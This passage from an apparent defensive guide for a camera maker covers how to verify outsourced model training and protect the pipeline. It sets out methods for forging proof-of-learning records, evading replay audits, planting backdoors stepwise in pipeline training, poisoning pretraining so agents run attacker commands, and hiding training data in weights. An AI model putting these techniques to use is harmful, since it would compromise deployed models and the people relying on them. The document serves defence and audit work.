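| Retrain everything | Initial weights, seeds, data order, settings | At least the cost of the training itself | Whoever does the retraining |
| Replay a random sample | The same, plus saved weights and commitments to them | About 3% to 30% in recent designs, plus storage | That the sample includes a bad step and the comparison exposes it |
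| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to data and weights, and the proof | Too high for routine training of large models | The proof system |
| Attested hardware | A signed statement that covers the code, data and weights | Low | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to the trainer who holds it |

In all four cases, the owner also has to trust the data.

### Why an honest rerun ends with different weights

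An owner who can retrain the whole model to check the trainer's work doesn't need the trainer. Retraining would also be a poor test, because two runs done as ordered end with different weights even if they start from the same weights and use the same pictures in the same order.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that honestly replaying a training run on a different accelerator gives slightly different results, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits works out (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor splits the long sums in a training step into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip and its software. The resulting differences change the weights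 from which the next step starts, so the gap between the two runs grows.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, repeated the run with the same initial weights and batches, and expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the entire run gave an error of 0.955, which put the repeat almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Restarting from recorded weights before every step reduced the error to 0.001. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced the error of the full rerun to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help on the larger ResNet-50.

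### Replaying recorded steps

The checker therefore has to work in short stretches, each starting from weights that the trainer saved. Jia and colleagues called their version proof-of-learning. They designed it mainly to let someone prove that he trained a model rather than stole it, but the same procedure applies to outsourced training:

1. The trainer saves the weights every $s$ steps. He also records which pictures went into each batch, their fingerprints, and the settings of every step. He signs and publishes the record in encrypted form.
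2. The checker examines the initial weights. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the random distribution he named.
3. The checker loads the saved weights $W_t$ and runs the next $s$ steps with the recorded pictures and settings, which gives $W'_{t+s}$.
4. The checker compares this result with the weights $W_{t+s}$ in the record and accepts the stretch if $\lVert W'_{t+s} - W_{t+s} \rVert \leq \delta$.
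5. The checker repeats this for other stretches and rejects the run if any of them fails.

The tolerance $\delta$ must be larger than the differences between honest computations and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

The test in step 2 is sensitive. ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps on average, and ResNet-50 after one. An owner who has fixed the seed can run a stronger check by regenerating the initial weights and comparing them directly. If training starts from someone else's network, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that network and for each earlier one, back to a random start.

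Storage depends on how often the trainer saves the weights. The CIFAR-10 run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly 1.1 megabytes. Saving them at every step needs about 84 gigabytes, while saving them once per epoch needs about 216 megabytes. For ResNet-152, at 240 megabytes a copy, the same schedules need 18.7 terabytes and 48 gigabytes. Saving once per epoch still gave an error well below that of a full rerun, and many trainers already do it to guard against crashes.

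The checker also needs the pictures. If the checker replays a tenth of every epoch, the chance of needing a given picture at least once in 200 epochs is $1 - 0.9^{200}$, which is practically 1. An owner who hires another firm to do the replay therefore has to show that firm the whole dataset.

### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose the checker replays a random share $q$ of the steps, and the trainer tampered with $k$ of them. Each bad step escapes the sample with probability $1-q$, so the chance of catching at least one is

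$$1 - (1-q)^k,$$

provided that the checker recognises every bad step he replays.

| Steps tampered with | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 22 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the checker recognises only nine in ten of the bad steps it replays, $q$ becomes $0.9q$ in the formula. With 10% of steps replayed and 22 bad ones, the chance of catching at least one falls from 90% to 87%. An imperfect comparison therefore does little harm if its misses are random, but far more if the attacker can choose changes that it always misses.

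The trainer must commit to a record of the training run before anyone chooses which steps to check. Otherwise the trainer can run those steps honestly and cheat on the rest.

The table shows that sampling is likely to catch long attacks, but a trainer may need to tamper with very few steps. In an experiment reported in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), two consecutive poisoned steps raised the attack success rate on a ResNet-18 network above 50%, and the rate stayed above 50% for up to 27 clean steps. Checking a 10% sample of steps would catch such an attack only 19% of the time. A trainer who edits the finished weights by hand tampers with only the last step.

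The owner should always replay the end of the run as well as a random sample of the rest. This rules out an edit after training and a burst of poisoning just before delivery, but not a short attack in the middle of the run that plants a backdoor designed to survive the remaining training.

### Records that pass without honest training

In the same year that Jia and colleagues published their scheme, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that the formula's condition can fail, because an attacker can produce a passing record with far less computation than training requires. The attacker places the saved weights so close together that every step between them falls within the tolerance, and alters the training images so that replaying the training on them barely changes the weights.

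This attack needed generous settings. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 steps between saved weights and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut both figures by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the attack failed. But they also found two attacks that need less computation and don't depend on the attacker choosing these settings.

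One attack exploits the fixed tolerance $\delta$. The attacker invents a series of weights leading gradually from a random start to the finished model, and records a step size close to zero. When the checker replays a step, the weights barely change. Consecutive weights in the invented series are also close together, so the difference between the replay and the record stays below $\delta$. The attacker passes even if the checker replays every step ($q = 1$).

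The other attack exploits the way Jia and colleagues choose what to replay. To save work, their checker examines only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that forged records contain big jumps. The attacker computes five large updates honestly and invents smaller ones for the rest of the epoch. A checker who examines only the five largest finds nothing wrong. Checking a random sample chosen after the commitment closes this gap.

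Both attacks support false claims of ownership, and neither plants a backdoor. But a trainer who can forge a training record that ends in any weights he chooses can forge one that ends in backdoored weights. An owner who ordered the training is better able to catch this than the checker in these experiments, because he set the step size and would notice a value near zero in the record. He is still vulnerable to a trainer who follows the settings but makes real changes small enough to fit within the tolerance.

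Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the tolerance to the size of the weight change. If $g$ is the recorded change and $g'$ the replayed one, the checker accepts only if $\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$. This also limits how far the two changes can differ in direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule stopped every attack known at the time. They prove that a tightest tolerance exists for any required acceptance rate of honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a real network, so the rule is not guaranteed to stop new attacks.

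### Checking each step as it happens

Proof-of-learning finds an attack after the owner has paid for the whole run. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), in which an auditor checks a step immediately after the trainer completes it. The auditor starts from the same weights $W_t$ as the trainer, freezes the early layers, and recomputes only the last layers' update. The auditor rejects the step if the two versions of the last layers differ by more than a threshold, which the auditor sets from the differences between honest runs.

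Freezing the early layers doesn't affect the comparison for a single training step. Each step calculates the changes to all layers from the same starting weights, so the last layers receive the same update whether or not the early ones change. From the second step on, the comparison becomes less accurate because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's haven't. Tests on up to four steps at a time confirmed this.

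The experiments used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one attack, the trainer mixed in samples that taught the model to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. With 10% of each batch poisoned, the models refused 16% to 56% of triggered requests. For three of the four models, replaying only the final layer revealed a clear difference at that level. For Llama-3.2-1B, replaying only the final layer revealed a difference only when half the batch was poisoned. The auditor had to replay a few more layers to detect smaller shares. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps before reporting, the difference was more than three times as large as for one poisoned step.

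Checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it. If checking a step costs about 30% as much as training it, checking every step adds about 30% to the bill, and checking a random tenth of the steps adds about 3%. The auditor needs the weights from before and after each checked step, so working remotely can require transferring a lot of data.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. Seddik and colleagues report how far poisoned updates stray from honest ones, but not how often a fixed threshold would raise a false alarm. They also assume that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware. All the attacks they tested change the training data. A trainer could instead run the declared step honestly and then edit the early layers by hand, and an auditor who compares only the last layers would miss it. Replaying some steps in full would cover that case.

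### Comparing gradients across different hardware

Few owners have the same chips as their contractor. Su and colleagues designed OVIG for this situation. It targets post-training, in which a contractor adapts an existing model to the owner's task. Under OVIG, the contractor saves the weights only at the end of each interval, which can be thousands of steps long.

The trainer commits to all the saved weights, and each interval must start from exactly the weights at which the previous one ended. The last saved weights must match the delivered model. Only then does a public source of randomness determine which intervals a committee replays. For each of them, a committee member reruns the steps and obtains weights $\widetilde{W}$, while the trainer committed to $\widehat{W}$. The member calculates the loss gradient for one batch at both points and takes the difference for each coordinate $j$:

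$$\Delta_j = \left| \nabla_j L(\widetilde{W}) - \nabla_j L(\widehat{W}) \right|.$$

A gradient is the list of numbers used in training to adjust each weight. Su and colleagues use gradients because scaling and other operations in the update can shrink the traces of tampering in the weights. They sort the differences and compare their percentiles with preset limits, because adding the differences into a single distance can hide a large deviation in a few places. They measured the limits during honest runs on ten models of graphics processor from two manufacturers, and in use they multiply them by three to allow for honest variation.

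The check was tested against four ways of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. The models were a language model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), ResNet-152 and an image generator. In each test, 200 of 1,000 intervals contained the manipulation. The check found all 200 and rejected no honest interval.

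An attacker who knows the rules can do better, so Su and colleagues also simulated one who makes the largest change that still passes. He tries to switch the model's answer on inputs where the correct answer only narrowly beat the next one. Without any check, he succeeded on 86% of these inputs with Qwen3-4B and on all of them with ResNet-152 and BERT. The table gives his success rate within each check's limits. "Distance check" is Su and colleagues' version of the comparison in proof-of-learning.

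| Model | Steps per interval | Distance check | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| BERT | 2,000 | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 or more | 100% | 0% |

For an owner, the ResNet figures are the most worrying evidence against simple distance checks, because ResNet is an ordinary image classifier. An accuracy test would not have helped either. In a separate run of 10,000 steps, the attacker changed how ResNet classified all ten target pictures, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

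The zeros for OVIG need some caution. The designers ran the comparison themselves, and the attack switches individual answers rather than installing a trigger that works on any picture. The designers also exclude attacks on the optimizer's internal state, the running averages that some training methods keep alongside the weights. Most importantly, the zeros apply only to intervals that the committee opens. In the formula for catching a bad step, $k$ now counts tampered intervals. A run of a million steps with 2,000 steps per interval has 500 intervals, and a 5% audit opens 25 of them. A trainer who poisons only one interval has a 95% chance of escaping. He would have to tamper with about 43 intervals before the committee had a 90% chance of catching him.

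False alarms add up in the same way. Before the limits were tripled, the highest false-alarm rate in the main tests was 0.433% of honest steps. The tripled limits produced almost no false alarms in most transfers to other hardware or settings, but limits calibrated on one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another. If false alarms at that rate were independent, an honest trainer would fail an audit of 25 intervals with probability $1 - 0.989^{25}$, or about 24%. The owner should calibrate the limits on his own task and agree with the trainer in advance to require a second replay before any accusation.

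Long intervals between saves make the scheme practical. When a model with 24.9 million weights is trained for a million steps, saving the weights at every step takes 90.6 tebibytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes. The scheme adds 3.1% to the training computation if the committee opens 1% of intervals, 14.3% if it opens 5%, and 28.4% if it opens 10%. These percentages include the work of all five committee members, who repeat each check independently, but exclude the one-time calibration.

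Because a small audit often misses a short attack, Su and colleagues have the trainer pay a deposit that he loses if caught. For the same run, they calculate a deposit of about $493 with a 5% audit. That deters a contractor who wants to save on computing, but someone planting a backdoor may expect to gain much more. By their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, each extra dollar the attacker expects to gain raises the necessary deposit by about $21 (0.95/0.045). A backdoor worth $100,000 to him would require a deposit of more than $2 million.

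OVIG also relies on an honest majority in the committee, and it does not keep the data in an audit private. A camera maker whose photographs show customers' homes may find that unacceptable.

### Several trainers on one model

Dividing the work among several trainers can make a small audit more effective. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption*, a different, randomly chosen trainer computes each step. Honest steps gradually overwrite a backdoor, which is called absorption. The owner checks a random tenth of the steps, rejects any bad updates found, and cuts the offender's selection weight by 20%.

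Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, working on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious trainer, no checks | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| 100 trainers, half malicious, no checks | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| The same 100, with 10% of steps checked | 7.20% | 80.06% |

The checks added 2.76% to the running time. Rejecting bad updates explains little of the improvement. The simulated check recognises 90% of bad steps, so at the start it reduces the share of steps that are malicious and accepted from 0.5 to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.455$. The penalties matter more, because they keep shifting work to honest trainers, whose steps gradually remove the backdoor. The 2026 paper takes its assumed 90% from PoTS, but the PoTS results are differences between updates and don't give a detection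 rate.

An owner with a single contractor gets none of this benefit, since there are no honest trainers to undo the damage. Even with several contractors, the result depends on the attackers not knowing when training ends, because otherwise they can wait and poison the last steps.

Trainers can also split the model itself. In pipeline-parallel training, each participant holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* shows that a participant in the middle can still attack the model, even though he sees neither the original inputs nor the final answers. The company, which works on decentralised training, split a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model into four parts and gave the attacker the second.

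The attacker needs a copy of the base model. Before the shared training starts, he trains his own part of that copy to produce unsafe answers whenever a prompt contains a trigger word, and records how the weights changed. During the real training, he adds that change to his part in small steps. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of prompts with the trigger, behaved normally without it, and showed no visible drop in performance on the task the client ordered. After additional safety training, the attack still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker added the whole change at once, the loss jumped visibly at the start, and the safety training removed the backdoor.

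Gensyn tested no defence. Full replay should in principle expose the instalments, because they don't follow from the recorded data, but the checker would need saved weights from every participant and a tolerance tight enough to catch small additions. An auditor who replays only the last layers would miss an attacker in the second of four parts. A camera maker may not know of this risk if its contractor rents computing power from such a network, so the contract should specify who may run any part of the training.

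### Proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would let the owner verify the training run without relying on samples or allowing a margin of error in which the trainer could hide a small change. The trainer commits to the data and the weights and produces a proof that the agreed calculation leads from one to the other. The owner can check the proof without repeating the training, and an auditor can check it without seeing the private data.

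Proofs of training are difficult to produce because, as Fang and colleagues explain, training is hard to express in a form from which a computer can generate proofs efficiently. Researchers have since built proofs of training for deep neural networks, including a 2024 scheme that Seddik and colleagues cite. But in 2026, Su and colleagues still described current systems as resource-intensive and difficult to deploy at scale for routine training of large models.

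A camera's network is far smaller than a modern language model, so an owner might still consider a proof of its training. The owner should ask for the measured proving time per step on a network of that size and multiply it by the number of steps. Even at one minute per step, proving the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run one after another would take 54 days.

Attested hardware needs much less computation because the trainer runs the calculation only once. The processor isolates the training program from the rest of the machine. It uses a key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement, called an attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the program. If the program also computes fingerprints of the data it reads and the weights it writes, the owner can link the delivered file to the agreed run.

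The protection's weakness is that it must hold against the person who has the machine. Su and colleagues report that recent research has found AI workloads in such protected areas can still be vulnerable through the processor's internal workings or the surrounding host system. A flaw that only leaks memory may expose the owner's photographs without altering the weights. If a flaw lets the trainer interfere with the program or extract the signing key, the statement becomes worthless, because he can then produce a valid signature for training that never took place.

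The owner can limit the damage from stolen attestation keys by requiring machines with the manufacturer's current security updates and by combining attestation with replay. Replay can still catch tampered steps when a trainer signs a false statement with a stolen key, because a checker recomputes the steps on another machine and compares the results.

### An honest run on poisoned data

None of these methods checks the quality of the data. Suppose an attacker added a few photographs with a trigger and a false label to the camera maker's collection before the maker computed its fingerprint. An honest trainer would use exactly the files the maker sent, in the agreed order and with the agreed code. Every replayed step would match, a zero-knowledge proof would be valid, and the hardware would sign an accurate statement. The model would still have the backdoor, because the agreed training produces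 it.

The same is true of a backdoor in the initial weights or a malicious loss function in the agreed code. If the contractor also collected or labelled the photographs, he doesn't need to cheat during training. A commitment prevents him from replacing the photographs later, and signed records can show who supplied them, but someone still has to check that the labels are right.

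## Protecting the training pipeline from intruders and bad components

An honest trainer can still deliver a backdoored model, because much of what goes into a training run comes from other people. To train the camera's classifier, the contractor might start from a network that a university published, install dozens of software packages, copy a script from a public repository and run everything on machines that several employees can log in to. Anyone who tampers with any of these can change the weights or steal the owner's photographs without the contractor noticing.

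Attackers have repeatedly compromised packages, build servers and accounts, mostly to steal passwords and keys. The evidence on poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

An attacker can poison a dataset that the trainer downloads without breaking into the trainer's systems. Berghoff and colleagues note that up to 30% of the labels in an existing dataset can be wrong by accident, so a few deliberate errors are hard to notice.

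A few poisoned training examples can be enough to compromise a model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She fine-tuned an open language model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

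Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned an earlier stage, also as a demonstration. Zhang trained three language models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The clean data didn't remove the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack still worked sometimes when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. An owner who starts from a published network therefore depends on data that neither the owner nor the trainer has seen.

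An attacker can also alter a checkpoint directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* lists among its "real incidents" a 2023 case in which researchers changed a popular open model to give false information on certain prompts, then uploaded it to a public hub. The altered model passed normal tests. This was also a demonstration, though strangers could have downloaded the model.

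Microsoft published two pieces of research on the subject in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that edits about ten neurons in a language model, each of which can force the model to output one piece of a command. Like the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues, Lazarus needs no training and uses neurons that matter little in ordinary use.

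TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which a model with 8 billion parameters was repairing a server. The model worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a command to download and run an outside script. An attacker could get the necessary access to the weights through a stolen account, a development pipeline or a storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the technique.

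Microsoft recommends using advanced AI agents to look for such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that a scanner that finds experimental edits may still miss those an attacker designs to evade it. Microsoft's researcher agrees that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The camera maker's contractor should make that comparison before the first training step, when the network should still match the publisher's copy exactly.

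### Model files that run code

A model file can also harm the computer that opens it. Many Python programs save models with pickle, a format that can contain code as well as numbers, and loading the file runs that code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious pickle files that the security firm JFrog found on public hubs in 2024.

Malicious code in a checkpoint can take over the trainer's machine, and malicious code in a delivered model can take over the computer on which the owner's engineer first opens it. Formats such as safetensors prevent this because they contain only named arrays of numbers. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A safe format stops only the malicious code.

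### Packages, scripts, build servers and accounts

A well-known attack on machine-learning software hit PyTorch, a widely used training library, in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly build, a test version released daily, needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the installer chose the public copy. This is called dependency confusion. According to PyTorch's security notice, people who installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package, which collected system details and files, including login keys, and sent them to the attacker. The stable releases weren't affected.

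The attacker replaced a software package and, as far as anyone has reported, altered no model, although Infosecurity Magazine calls the attack an example of "model swaps and backdoors". He could have altered one, since a package runs with the same permissions as the training program that loads it.

In a similar incident on 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework on PyPI. The Finnish trade publication ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used the framework. The code stole cloud keys and targeted automated build systems. PyPI removed both versions in under an hour, but Microsoft told anyone who had installed them to rebuild the whole environment and replace every key, because going back to a clean version wasn't enough.

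Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack on training scripts in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*. They hid malicious logic in what looked like a convenient helper module for training, and 93.3% of the participants in their user study failed to notice it.

Build servers turn source code into finished packages and publish them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an attack on 1 June 2026 in which the operators of a worm called Miasma hijacked a build server's publishing credentials. They released malicious versions of 32 packages under the name of Red Hat's cloud services. The packages carried valid signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. The worm later reached Microsoft's code repositories. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying it restored the repositories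 after a review and notified a small number of customers.

Staff accounts are often both the attackers' means of entry and their target. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports attacks on Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to language models. In each case, the attackers used stolen credentials within hours to explore the victims' cloud systems. On 29 October 2026, a marketplace for the Cursor code editor offered a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for around 11 hours, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the extension tried to install a lasting remote-access backdoor on the developer's computer. An attacker using that backdoor could write to the folder where the trainer keeps finished weights if the developer has write access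 to it.

None of these is a confirmed case of a contractor or an intruder altering the weights of a model on an edge device. The intruders had access that might have allowed it, but they took credentials, which are easier to sell. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such tampering doesn't happen. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, knows of very few successful sabotage operations of any kind, but notes that victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to publicize what they did. If a camera failed because of a backdoor, the failure would also look like an ordinary mistake.

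### Training data hidden in the weights

Malicious training code can also leak the owner's data through the model. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) consider code that runs on a secure platform and cannot contact its author, so its only output is the finished model. A contractor who trains on his own machines doesn't need this attack, because he can keep a copy of the data. The attack is useful to an outsider who wrote a script or library that an honest trainer uses.

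The simplest version waits until training is finished. A 32-bit weight has more precision than the model needs, so the code replaces the lowest $b$ bits of every weight with bits of compressed, encrypted training data. A model with $\ell$ weights can hold $\ell b$ bits. For one million weights and 18 bits per weight, that is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 18 = 18{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 2.25 \text{ megabytes},$$

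or about 150 of the camera maker's photographs at 15 kilobytes each. ResNet-152, with 60 million weights, could hold about 9,000.

Song and colleagues hid 8.3 million bits in a CIFAR-10 model with 460,000 weights. The model's accuracy fell from 92.89% to 92.75%, which an owner couldn't distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. The attacker can recover the hidden data perfectly just by reading the low bits of the weights and decrypting them.

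The attacker needs the model's weights. If the owner keeps the model on a server, customers can send it pictures but can't read its weights. But a camera maker puts a copy of the weights in every camera, so the attacker can buy one and read the weights from its memory unless the device protects the file.

Quantization makes this version of the attack much harder. If the attacker overwrites the lowest 18 bits of the weight 0.1234 from the earlier example, the result lies between 0.1230 and 0.1250. Every value in that range rounds to the integer 25, so quantization erases the hidden bits. Very large weights can keep a trace of them, but not the complete string that the attacker needs to decrypt. Kim and colleagues confirm that quantization and pruning (removing weights that matter little) destroy data hidden in the low bits. An owner who wants to keep or share the full-precision file can get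 the same protection by overwriting those bits with random noise, which Song and colleagues say doesn't affect the model's performance.

Other encodings don't depend on the low bits. Song and colleagues also changed the loss so that the sign of each weight stored one bit. One million weights hold only 125 kilobytes this way. But rounding to 8 bits changes a sign only where the weight becomes zero, so much of the data should survive. In their CIFAR-10 test, the signs held 56 small greyscale images, which the attacker recovered with an average error of 3.5 grey levels out of 255. The model's accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points.

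They also describe an attack that works without access to the weights. The code adds artificial pictures to the training set and encodes the secret in their labels. The attacker later shows the same pictures to the finished model and reads the secret from its answers. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 25 training pictures and lowered the model's accuracy by 0.69 points. Encrypting the weights on the camera wouldn't stop someone who can feed exact pictures to the classifier. But a record of the training batches would show the attack, because it added about 49,000 pictures to a training set of 50,000.

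Later work has made the hidden data harder to remove. Kim and colleagues' method, GradLock, writes the data into selected weights before training begins and then blocks updates to them, so training adjusts the other weights to compensate. They report almost perfect recovery on three image collections and say that the data survives quantization, pruning and fine-tuning, so an owner cannot rely on compression to remove it.

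GradLock has a weakness during training. Kim and colleagues assume that the user doesn't monitor the gradients, but weights that never change should be easy to find in a series of saved checkpoints. Regenerating the initial weights from the agreed seed would also expose it. Neither check helps after training if the trainer kept only the final file. Song and colleagues found that some encodings distort the distribution of the weights, but the owner has to know what distribution is typical for that network to notice. The attack through added pictures leaves no visible distortion.

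### Controls, in the order the trainer applies them

1. The trainer pins every dependency. A lock file lists each package with its exact version and cryptographic hash, and the installer refuses anything else. This proves that the package is the one someone listed, provided that the tool really compares the hashes. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a flaw from September 2026 in which four AI coding tools accepted a pinned version of a plugin without checking the code they had fetched. Pinning also preserves a bad package if the trainer lists it on the wrong day. Waiting a week before adopting a new release would have avoided the PyTorch, Agent Framework and Claude Code incidents, although urgent security fixes can't wait that long.

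2. The trainer isolates the training machine. It has no outgoing internet connection, reads the photographs from storage that it can't write to, and uses credentials that expire when the run ends. A malicious package can then still damage the model, but it can't send stolen files to its author. The weights file remains as a way out, which is why the owner should also check for hidden data.

3. Everyone exchanges models in a format that can't contain code. This protects the computers that load the file. It gives no information about how the model behaves.

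4. The trainer signs the finished file. He computes its hash and signs it with a private key, preferably one locked in a separate hardware device, and the owner checks the signature with a public key that he obtained by another route. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly this file. It shows who delivered the weights, not that they are harmless. If an intruder changed them an hour before signing, the signature is just as valid.

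5. The training system writes a provenance record, which links the hash of the finished weights to the hashes of the data, the starting network, the code and the settings, and names the machine and the account that started the run. Signing the record prevents later changes to it. The Miasma packages show the limit, since the intruders controlled the system that issued the record. Replay can test whether the record is true.

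6. The trainer delivers a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of every component in the model and the software that produced it. For a trained model, it should include datasets and starting networks as well as packages. It proves nothing about the quality of the components. Its value comes later, when someone announces that a package was malicious and the camera maker can look up which of its models came from a run that used it.

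These controls mainly stop outsiders. A dishonest trainer can follow all six and sign a backdoored model.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to most products with a digital connection sold in the EU. The camera maker counts as the manufacturer and keeps the legal duties even if it outsources the training. It must exercise due diligence when using third-party components, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, and draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies. It must also supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Home security cameras are on the Act's list of important products, so their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised standards.

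The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A backdoor that someone is using against installed cameras would probably qualify, since the Act defines a vulnerability broadly. It is less clear whether the compulsory bill of materials must include a weights file, because the Act's definition of software refers to computer code. The owner should settle this in the contract.

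Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires measures in high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components and attempts to extract confidential information. A camera that identifies people by their faces could count as high-risk, but one that tells people from dogs normally would not. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

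American guidance is voluntary for a private camera maker. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends checking training data for poisoning and tampering before use and protecting weights from unauthorised changes. Its title refers to much larger models, but both practices suit a small classifier. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes and signing each approved revision. An owner can make any of these practices binding by writing them into the contract.

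### Contract terms for the camera

The terms below are one way to do so. The time limits are suggestions, except where they refer to the law.

| The trainer agrees to | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use the starting network, code and package list that the owner approved, and ask before changing any of them | Gives both sides a fixed list to check the run against |
| Adopt new package releases only after seven days, except for urgent security fixes | Others often discover a malicious release within days |
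| Train on an isolated machine and name everyone who can write to the data or weights | Limits theft and narrows the search after an intrusion |
| Deliver only weights, in a format without code, with a signature | Protects the owner's computers and exposes a file swapped on the way |
| Deliver a signed provenance record and a bill of materials that includes datasets and starting networks | Fills the possible gap in the Cyber Resilience Act and supports replay |
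| Report any intrusion or malicious component within 24 hours of discovering it, and list the affected models within 48 | Leaves the owner time to prepare its own notification |
| Keep the code, records and saved weights for the cameras' support period, but delete the photographs when the owner asks | Lets the owner investigate or retrain years later without leaving private pictures with the contractor |
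| Hold subcontractors to the same terms | Covers rented machines and outside labelling firms |

The reporting deadline needs its own clause because the camera maker's legal deadline starts only when the maker learns of the problem. If the trainer reports late, the maker wouldn't necessarily be in breach, but customers' backdoored cameras would stay in use in the meantime.

A small camera maker may not be able to get all of this from a large contractor. In that case, it should insist on the approved package list, the safe format and the signature, which require very little from the trainer, and keep its own copy of the photographs and their hashes.

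## Scanning the delivered model for backdoors and cleaning it

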